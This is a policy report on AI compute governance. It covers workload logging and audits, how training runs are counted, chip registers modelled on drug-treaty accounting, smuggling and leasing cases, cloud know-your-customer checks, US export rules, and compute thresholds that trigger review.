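A more ambitious proposal came from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow development of the most capable AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all of its compute, including small jobs. The log would record each workload's chip-hours, chip type, time and user, with further details depending on the type of work.

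For research jobs, the company would keep the code and datasets. It would also record any AI agent that launched the job and any further jobs or agents the job started, because software can now start a series of jobs without a person approving each one. For inference, the company would log the model, the number of tokens and whether the output was later used in training. The log would include transcripts unless the company had promised customers not to keep their text.

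The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human classifiers to sort the work. Any work that helped make AI more capable would count as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in service would count as idle.

In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to customer work that later feeds into training. Misuse detection and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The company would publish these shares regularly, for example every two weeks, along with its methods, chip-conversion ratios, unresolved discrepancies and estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. A third-party auditor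 would verify the result.

The random sample would catch large misclassifications more reliably than small ones. If mislabelled projects used 10% of the compute in the sampled category, 30 independent draws would miss them all only about 4% of the time. If they used 2%, the draws would miss them all about 55% of the time. Drawing a mislabelled project helps only if its published description is honest and detailed enough for a reader to spot the problem.

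The sample also covers only compute that is already in the log. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) splits the auditor's work into checking that visible compute matches the claimed shares and checking that the company has no hidden compute. The second job is much harder to do from company records alone. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would give auditors access like that of privileged employees, which is much more than a light records scheme would provide.

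Dean and Larsen claim that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They consider their basic method, in which a company keeps the log and publishes the shares, too weak to verify a slowdown. The 6% figure is a projection for a system they are still asking companies to build, and no trial has measured auditors' errors against a known allocation. In their blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

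Even if the estimate is right, 6% can be a lot of compute. If it refers to the total compute of a company with a million H100s, the error could cover 60,000 chips, which would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is enough for an unreported run above the former American threshold. Larsen and Dean also discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of compute. With an error of six percentage points, a company that reported 15% could actually be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

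Percentages also do not show total compute. A company that doubled its chips and kept the same allocation would double the compute it uses for capabilities research, but its published percentages would not change. A compute authority would therefore need the disclosure to include total H100-equivalent hours. The workload log is still the most useful part of the plan because it would preserve evidence of work that the American and European counts tend to miss.

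### Runs that are hard to count

Suppose Developer A trains a model for 40 days, discards it because it has stopped improving, and starts again. The abandoned run used about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the successful one 3.1 × 10^26. The American proposal applied to any run above 10^26 FLOP, so Developer A would have had to report both. The EU counts compute by model, so it is less clear how to treat the abandoned run. A good record would list the finished model's total and the project's total of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP on separate lines.

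Small experiments create a larger gap. A thousand H100s running at 40% utilisation can perform 10^23 FLOP in about three days. A company that ran 2,000 such experiments would use 2 × 10^26 FLOP without any single run coming near the American threshold. It might learn from them how to train a better model with less compute. Lifland argues that limiting only the large runs would let these improvements accumulate and then produce a sudden jump when a large run went ahead.

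Counting everything towards a threshold can also give developers a reason to run fewer safety tests, since those tests could push a model over the line. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats the choice of which activities to count as a central difficulty, and one of its aims is to avoid discouraging responsible risk management. A company could record all its work, label the safety tests and leave them out of the total that triggers a report. Reviewers would then need to check some of the labels, since companies would have a reason to label ordinary experiments as safety tests.

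The choice of formula matters for reinforcement learning. The model first generates many attempts at a task, using about two operations per weight for each token, and then learns from the useful attempts, using about six. If it generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the total is about 26 operations per weight for each token it learns from. A company that counted only the learning step would report less than a quarter of that total. In the sample record, the figure for the reinforcement-learning stage would fall from 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to about 3 × 10^24.

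This error mattered less when the EU drafted its law. Pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an article by the research institute Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and other later stages. Counting chip-hours includes the missing attempts, as long as the company assigns the chips that generate them to the same project as the chips that update the weights.

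Compute is even harder to account for when a model is trained on another model's output. Suppose a developer uses its 900-billion-weight model to write 10 trillion tokens, then trains a new 100-billion-weight model on them. Training the new model takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Writing the tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which brings the total to 2.4 × 10^25, above the threshold. That total excludes the compute used to train the larger model, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from that training.

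Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) list this technique, called distillation, among the loopholes in compute thresholds, along with fine-tuning and enlarging an existing model. Adding every ancestor's compute to every descendant's total would close the loophole crudely, because one large model can help produce hundreds of small ones, and each would then look like a frontier project. A lineage entry is more useful because it would show the reviewer that a small run had a very capable parent, without counting the parent's training compute again.

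The entry is hardest to complete when the parent model belongs to another company. The developer may have bought the text from a supplier that does not know or won't say which model wrote it. The AI Futures Project recognises the same problem in its plan for limiting research compute, because an outside company could generate training data and send it back. It proposes that AI companies agree not to buy such data. A records scheme could instead require the supplier to report which model generated the text and how many tokens it produced.

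Companies can also split a run. If one trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sold the weights to another, which added 9 × 10^25 more, the finished model would have used 1.8 × 10^26, but neither company's run would have exceeded the American threshold. European rules would handle this case better, because both stages are above 10^25 and the second is far more than a third of the first. Two companies that each stayed just below 10^25 would be harder to notice, and the second would need the first one's figures to calculate the cumulative total.

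A single developer can try something similar by spreading its work over several cloud companies. Divided equally among four providers, the sample run would appear as four jobs of 54 million chip-hours and about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP each. The developer would still have to report the whole run, but a dishonest one might hope that no provider would notice. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic that this kind of splitting can be detected from what cloud companies could realistically observe. If every provider recorded the same identification number for the run, an honest developer's jobs would be easy to add up. For dishonest developers, an authority would have to combine the chip-hours that each provider had billed to the same customer and its affiliates.

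## Records of chips bought, held and rented

Records from chip makers, sellers and cloud companies can expose compute that a developer has left out of its own reports. If Developer A reports one run on 100,000 H100s but its suppliers have sold it 150,000, an authority can ask how the other 50,000 were used, even if it doesn't know of a second run. Hardware records can't show what a chip computed, but they do show the most computing a company could have done.

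### From factory to scrap

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how governments might enforce an international AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, the main maker of advanced processors, also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. They think a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today because it would be too large and complex to build unseen.

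After packaging, a designer such as NVIDIA often sells the chip to a server maker, which sells the finished machine to a cloud company, a developer or a dealer. The machine's owner may keep it in someone else's building, and may rent it to a second company that rents it by the hour to a third. At most of these steps, two parties have a reason to keep a record.

| Step | Who could record it | Who could confirm it | How the trail can break |
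|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture and packaging | TSMC | Chip designer, from its order | Faulty chips never reach a buyer |
| Sale to a server maker | Chip designer | Server maker | Stock waits in a warehouse |
| Sale of the server | Server maker | Buyer, and customs if it crosses a border | The buyer is a front company |
| Installation | Owner | Data-centre operator | The owner moves the server later |
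| Renting | Cloud provider | Renter | The renter resells its hours |
| Repair | Owner | Manufacturer, under warranty | The replacement has a new serial number |
| Resale or scrapping | Owner | New owner or recycler | The owner reports working chips as scrap |

Records are best for the early steps in the supply chain, because TSMC and NVIDIA both need accurate counts to get paid. Records become less reliable once a dealer can resell the server, and there may be none when an owner throws a machine away.

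### A register of chips

A chip register would combine these separate records. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only two include identity checks by companies that rent out compute.

Each entry would need an identifier, an owner, a location, a history of transfers and, eventually, a retirement date. The manufacturer could assign the identifier at packaging. A secret key inside the chip would be better evidence than a printed serial number, which is easy to swap, because the chip could answer a coded challenge that a copy could not. The owner field should name the ultimate parent company as well as the local subsidiary. A street address is enough for the location, since the authority doesn't need to know which rack a server occupies.

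Transfers need the most care. If the seller can remove a chip from its account before the buyer has accepted it, the chip may disappear from the records. Keeping the chip on the seller's account until the buyer accepts it prevents this. Suppose a server maker sells 8,000 chips to a dealer, and the dealer confirms delivery. If the dealer then sells them to a company that refuses to register, they stay on the dealer's account and the dealer has to explain where they are. Honest dealers would therefore have a reason to turn such customers away, though a dishonest dealer could still sell the chips and close down.

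A chip's retirement also needs evidence from someone other than the owner, such as a recycler's list of the serial numbers of the chips it destroyed. Registering whole servers would cut the entries for 100,000 H100s to 12,500, but engineers replace individual boards, so each server's entry would still need a list of its chips.

None of this deals with chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that most of these chips would enter the system through declarations when an agreement begins. A company that left 10,000 chips out of its first declaration could file accurate reports about all the others for years.

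### How the drug treaties compare national figures

Drug control has used this kind of accounting for longer. Morphine is legal to make and sell but worth far more to some illegal buyers, so governments have to allow enough supply for medical use while keeping track of it. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961, amended in 1972), the 13 independent experts of the International Narcotics Control Board compare the governments' figures. The parallels with chips that follow are original analysis and do not come from the treaties.

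Under Article 19 of the convention, each government estimates how much of each drug it will need in the coming year for medicine and research, for making other drugs, and for stocks. The Board examines the estimates and can ask for an explanation. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one for it as far as possible. A government that finds it needs more can file a supplementary estimate and explain why.

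Under Article 20, governments then file statistical returns on actual production, manufacture, consumption, seizures and year-end stocks by the following 30 June, and on imports and exports every quarter. Article 31 also requires paperwork for each shipment. The exporting government must see an import certificate before it authorises a shipment, and it sends a copy of its authorisation to the importing government. The importing government later returns the authorisation marked with the amount that arrived, so the exporting government learns if, for example, 100 kilograms left and only 80 arrived.

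Suppose a country estimates that it needs 500 kilograms of a drug and reports importing 450, but two exporting countries report sending it 300 and 260. The total of 560 is 60 above the estimate and 110 above the declared imports, which neither exporter could have found from its own records. Under Article 21, the Board may notify governments when exports to a country exceed its estimate. Those governments must then stop authorising further exports of that drug to the country for the year, unless there is a new estimate or the drug is needed to treat the sick.

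The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking covers precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Acetic anhydride, for example, has many industrial uses but is also used to turn morphine into heroin. Under Article 12, a government can ask to be notified of shipments of the most closely controlled precursors before they leave. The notice lists the exporter, importer, chemical, quantity, and expected port and date. Since 2006, governments have been able to exchange these notices through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board.

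Advance notice may be the most useful part to copy for chips, because officials in the importing country could ask before shipment whether the buyer has a building and a power contract to match the order. An order for 5,000 eight-chip servers, for example, implies a load of about 51 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) summarises a case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, in which American prosecutors allege that an intermediary had no capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. The charges are not yet proven, but if they are true, asking about power before shipment might have exposed the problem.

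Yearly estimates would transfer less well to chips. Health ministries can estimate the need for morphine from the number of patients and operations, but a developer may want every chip it can afford. An estimate of chip purchases would therefore be only a forecast to compare with later sales. Closing stocks matter more for chips than for morphine, because patients use up morphine while chips can be reused.

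Chips are easier to track than drugs in one respect. Frontier AI chips all come from a few known factories, and for now smugglers have to divert them from legal supply, whereas much of the world's heroin and cocaine comes from illegal producers and never appears in records of legal supply.

Trade figures already allow a crude comparison of this kind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an analysis of customs records in which China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because customs offices often record imports by country of origin and exports by the next known destination. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore count as a Chinese import from Malaysia without counting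 as a Malaysian export to China. Chip reporting forms would need a consistent rule for recording origin and destination before anyone compared the totals.

Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States wanted the country to monitor every shipment of NVIDIA chips, Fortune (2025) reported. In November 2026, the minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

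### A stock balance

The same arithmetic produces a stock balance for a single company. Suppose a cloud company starts the year with 60,000 H100s and files the figures below.

| Entry | H100s |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 60,000 |
| Bought | + 50,000 |
| Sold | − 5,000 |
| Retired | − 1,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 104,000 |
| Declared closing stock | 100,000 |
| Unexplained | 4,000 |

The missing 4,000 chips are just under 4% of the expected stock. At 40% utilisation they could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. They would need about two years to reach New York's threshold of 10^26.

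The company may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps 3,000 of the chips were still at sea on 31 December, 600 had gone back to the manufacturer for repair, and 400 had failed without anyone updating the file. Reviewers could check each of these claims against another party's records. If the seller's records show that the last delivery arrived in October, the 3,000 chips were not at sea in December, and at least that many are still missing.

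Records can also balance and still be false. If the company claimed 5,000 retirements instead of 1,000, the expected stock would fall to 100,000 and the gap would disappear. If it bought 10,000 extra chips from an unregistered dealer and omitted both the purchase and the chips, its books would still balance. Cross-matching exposes an omitted purchase only when the seller has reported the sale.

Reviewers should also balance the records for each chip model separately. In a total measured in H100-equivalents, a surplus of one model can cancel a shortage of another, and if two companies convert at different rates, their totals will differ even when no chip is missing.

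The best-known real gap in these records concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centres in Malaysia. Epoch cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA AI chips (GPUs) between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. NVIDIA's inventory of the sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The difference of 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. Most of those chips appear to be newer models, so Epoch estimates that they amount to roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole cluster in the 90-day example run.

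The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, and Epoch's model does not rule out that it diverted none. An inventory can miss servers in storage or at sites the visitors never saw. Still, the case suggests that comparing imports with equipment on site can raise a serious question without any information about training. The lower figure depended on NVIDIA's access to the buildings, and a public authority working from records might have had only Megaspeed's own count.

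### How far ownership can already be traced

Despite the industry's secrecy, Epoch has attributed 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to an owning company, Koopmanschap and Barten report. Epoch assigns 1.12 million of the rest to China as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, so reports from these five companies would cover most of it.

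"Attributed" is a looser term here than "registered". Epoch AI starts with chip sellers' revenue and divides the chips among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It does not track serial numbers. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's NVIDIA chips from its "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. The error was about 250 times the 4,000-chip gap in the stock balance. Such estimates can be used to identify the large owners, but not to audit any one of them.

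The figures also differ from what a regulator would want in timing and coverage. NVIDIA records revenue when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and installation may come weeks or months later. Epoch's ownership count doesn't include the country where a chip operates, and a separate effort to identify large data centres had located only 15% of the chips.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud companies that own them. An authority that looked only at ownership records would therefore see little of the compute used by two of the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips five large developers use, but a cloud company could work out its own customers' use from its invoices.

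### Checking the customers who rent

Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to establish who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for cloud companies. A provider would verify a large customer's incorporation, directors and beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would also ask for a general description of the work, keep records of access granted or refused, and watch for use that didn't match the description.

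The checks would begin at a threshold of total FLOP, set at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023. Providers could apply the threshold using their billing records, without seeing a customer's data. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours. But the provider may not know the utilisation, and at full 16-bit speed the same total would take only 28 million hours. A cautious provider would start its checks at 28 million hours, or at 14 million if the customer might train with 8-bit numbers.

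Providers would report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggest including companies on sanctions lists, those with unexplained funding, and those asking for far more compute than current leading models need. They concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Training and inference can both use many chips, and some providers sell services designed so that they can't see the customer's work. The network linking the chips and the pattern of hours used may give some indication of the purpose without exposing any code.

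Reporting rules for AI compute could run into the same enforcement problems as those for banks. American regulators barely enforced the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Customers split their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting level. A developer might similarly split a training run across cloud providers. The providers could detect this by comparing information about their customers, but competition law may restrict what rivals can share.

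In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, later applied existing law to rented compute. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that supplying chips to a cloud company might require a licence if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese customers for weapons or military-intelligence purposes. A supplier that didn't know the purpose had no such duty, but the bureau said companies must not deliberately avoid finding out.

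The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access to chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still listed the bill as pending in early December 2026.

The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another listed country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit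 work, so this measure avoids the ambiguity over number formats in the earlier American cluster proposal.

The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the rule applies to customers far smaller than those covered by the laws on large training runs. The limit covers combined capacity across data centres that share work, including access through intermediaries. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed before it took on the customer. The Vanguard USA adds that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence and that commercial recommendation systems are exempt.

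To show that it didn't know of a forbidden use, an exporter is expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Private companies therefore have to pass evidence about renters back up the supply chain. The rule is meant to keep compute from certain countries, so it doesn't cover an American developer that rents 100,000 chips in Ohio.

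### Licences and location checks

Export licences can also create records of chips after sale. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider licences for sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, a chip closely related to the H100. According to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the seller must identify downstream users, disclose likely remote users and restrict resale. The chips must also pass through an American testing laboratory, and total shipments to China may not exceed half the volume of equivalent sales to American users.

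The laboratory visit would let officials count the chips reliably at one point on the route. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone could audit the later conditions, because chips can move after import and shell companies can hide the real user. Experience has not shown whether they are right, since none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that NVIDIA later said it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

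The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the transactions. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, a brief news summary, describes the reports as monthly. If so, Commerce will receive a monthly list of chips entering those countries for American companies, but a list of deliveries doesn't show whether a chip is still there a year later.

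To address that gap, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require a way of tracking the location or monitoring the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last of the congressional leaders involved agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access. Neither act was yet law. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a House committee's March text, which gave Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and accepted periodic inventories at the buyer's site as one method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner could prepare for a predictable visit.

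The chip itself can also be used to check its location. A trusted computer sends it a coded message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the computer measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after five milliseconds can't have come from more than about 500 kilometres away. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Using several such computers in different places can narrow the area, but Tang and Tran describe early demonstrations as accurate only to a few hundred miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but not always enough to show which side of a border a chip is on. They see the method mainly as a way to identify chips that stop replying or reply from an unexpected country.

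The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation. At the end of November, it announced that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The feasibility objection is therefore hard to sustain for the newest chips, although Tang and Tran had found in February that NVIDIA's location feature seemed limited to its Blackwell generation.

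### Smuggling, leasing chains and small buyers

Smuggling is the clearest evidence that sales records can lose track of chips. Epoch estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered, and Epoch's model allows for 10% to 80%.

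A register could show which account these chips last belonged to, though not where they went after they disappeared. A buyer that kept losing chips would then find it harder to order more. The register would probably hinder large diversions more than small ones. The Supermicro case accounts for about half the H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations, while other entries involve a college student with six chips and sellers with a few thousand. A smuggler who recruited 50 small buyers with clean records might lose one at a time without much disruption.

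Leasing chains are a harder problem because the chips never go missing. Fortune (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on rented NVIDIA servers and take the models home. Malaysia said it was verifying the report. If the report was accurate, even a perfect chip register would have shown every server in its proper place, and only the rental records could have identified the customer.

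Rental records may name the wrong company. If a Malaysian data centre rents 5,000 chips to a broker, which rents them to a Singaporean firm with a parent company in Beijing, the data centre's invoice names only the broker. A records scheme could require each company in the chain to identify its customer and pass that customer's identity and hours of use back to the data centre. This would help when a broker is careless, but a dishonest broker could still invent customers. Corporate ownership can be almost as hard to trace. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, describes multiple ultimate owners behind Megaspeed, some with possible Chinese ties.

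Closer checks also increase the burden on people who pose little risk. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022. They expect a much smaller burden for compute because few providers and customers would exceed a high threshold. But Tang and Tran explain that if a developer can divide a run among ten clusters, the authority may need to set the threshold ten times lower. Universities, start-ups and ordinary companies would then face more logging and identity checks.

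Small owners could stay on the register with lighter duties. A university with 64 H100s would need more than 12 years to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a yearly report of its computing would be of little use. The seller could register the purchase, and the university would report only a resale, a move abroad or a disposal. Selling old machines would still involve some paperwork, and some buyers might pay less for chips with a reporting duty attached. A full exemption would avoid both problems, but it would also let smugglers obtain chips through buyers who didn't have to report what happened to them.

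## Compute thresholds that trigger a review

Registers, rental checks and run records would produce more filings than a panel of specialists could read, so the authority needs a rule for choosing which cases to review. The trigger can be a run, a company, a cluster, a purchase or a discrepancy. Each catches different cases, and some give notice months earlier than others.

### Six kinds of trigger

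| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP in one run | The largest single projects | Many small runs, split runs, distilled models | Before training if developers report their plans, otherwise during it |
| A developer's total over a period | Discarded runs, experiments, runs split within one company | Work divided between companies | When the period's figures arrive, often after training |
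| Cluster speed | Sites that could host a large run | Runs spread over several sites, long runs on smaller clusters | Before training, once the cluster is ready |
| Chips bought | Growing capacity, whatever its use | Rented chips and old stock | Often months before training |
| Sharp rise on past use | Newcomers catching up quickly | Steady growth at a large company | After the first report that shows the rise |
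| Mismatch between reports | Omissions and mistakes | Anything that both parties leave out or only one records | Usually after training |

The laws now in force mostly use the total compute for one run. A trigger that counted only completed arithmetic would select the 100,000-chip example run on day 30, when it reaches 10^26 FLOP, but a rule based on the planned total could select it before it starts. Cloud companies could also warn partway through a run. Ansari describes a version of customer checks in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and raises an alert at set fractions of the threshold. For the example run, an alert at half of 10^26 FLOP would come on day 15.

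A yearly total for each developer would catch the company with 2,000 small experiments, since their 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be counted together. But the total would also include inference. A company that kept 100,000 H100s busy all year at 40% utilisation would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP even if it trained nothing and only answered customers' questions. Excluding inference solves this, but reviewers then depend on the company's own labels for its jobs.

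Whether a cluster exceeds a speed threshold can depend on the number format used to measure its speed. The example cluster falls just under a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic but well over it in 8-bit, so two honest owners of identical clusters could reach opposite conclusions about whether to report. With total processing performance, the measure in the November export rule, they would reach the same conclusion, because the cluster scores about 1.58 billion in either format. That is just below 1.6 billion, the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

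Counts of total FLOP can have the same ambiguity. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would count the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

A speed limit also needs a rule for where one cluster ends and another begins. Ansari notes that the 2023 US order covered clusters with networking above 100 gigabits a second. An owner might try to avoid such a rule by joining two halls of 50,000 chips with a slower link. That could badly slow ordinary training, in which the chips exchange updates constantly. Reinforcement learning needs fewer such exchanges, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), so a developer loses less by spreading it across sites.

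A trigger based on chip purchases would give the earliest notice but the least information. Developer A rents its chips, so the authority would first hear from cloud company B, which may have bought them for hundreds of customers.

CITES selects some wildlife exports for review because they have risen sharply, but a similar rule for compute has to allow for industry-wide growth. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If Developer A's largest run a year earlier used 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the new one would be 3.9 times as large, which is about average growth. A trigger set at a doubling would flag most leading developers every year, while one set at a tenfold rise would mainly flag newcomers.

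A mismatch is the best of these triggers for exposing a false report, but its usefulness depends on how often reports arrive. A cloud company's first monthly invoice might reveal a mismatch with the developer's reported chip-hours while training was still under way. Chip registers are updated less often. Scher and colleagues propose that countries update theirs at least every 90 days, so the whole example run could fit between two updates.

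### The figures in use and proposed

Heim and Koessler compare possible thresholds with the most advanced models as of 2024, which had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold of 10^25 covered those models, including, by outside estimates, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They might already show early signs of dangerous abilities, which was one reason to include them. The US order's threshold of 10^26 covered only larger models, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model of that size.

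State laws in California and New York use the same 10^26 threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that by April 2025, two public models had already passed it and about 30 had passed the EU's threshold.

The separate US threshold of 10^23 for biological models is more doubtful. Specialised biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for these tools, because many more organisations can afford such runs and researchers know less about how the tools improve with compute.

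The strictest thresholds come from Scher and colleagues, who want to stop progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. This is a little below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, which leaves some room for better algorithms. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform that much computation, so a hobbyist is unlikely to pass the threshold by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Nobody can recall public weights, but governments might still prevent large changes to them.

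Other proposals allow much more. Koopmanschap and Barten compare plans by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, both of which would license training from 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with regulation thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25. This ten-thousandfold spread reflects how much risk the proposers would accept more than any measured danger point. Scher and colleagues set their limits low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities.

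| Threshold | Where it appears | When the example run would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Scher and colleagues, monitoring | After about 4 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Scher and colleagues, ban on further training of existing models | Does not apply to a new model |
| 10^23 FLOP | 2023 US order (revoked), biological models | Does not apply |
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues, ban | After about 7 hours |
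| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; licensing in Miotti's and Aguirre's plans | Day 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York laws; 2023 US order (revoked) | Day 30 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban in Miotti's and Aguirre's plans | Never: the run ends at 31% of it |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Scher and colleagues, largest unmonitored cluster | Before training, by a factor of 6,250 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti's cap on speed | Before training, by a factor of about 10 |
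| 10^20 FLOP/s | 2023 US order (revoked); Aguirre's cap on speed | Not in 16-bit arithmetic; before training in 8-bit |

### The argument for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler begin their case for compute with scaling laws. Models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors, and smaller errors tend to bring greater abilities. These "laws" are observed patterns and could stop holding.

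The next premise is that more capable models can do more harm. A model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. People also rely more heavily on a capable model, so its failures do more damage.

The argument for compute thresholds is also practical. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the code. Staying below the threshold should also have a drawback, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. Since compute is expensive, the burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it.

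Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that an authority should use compute to decide which models to examine, and use the examination to decide what safeguards the developer needs.

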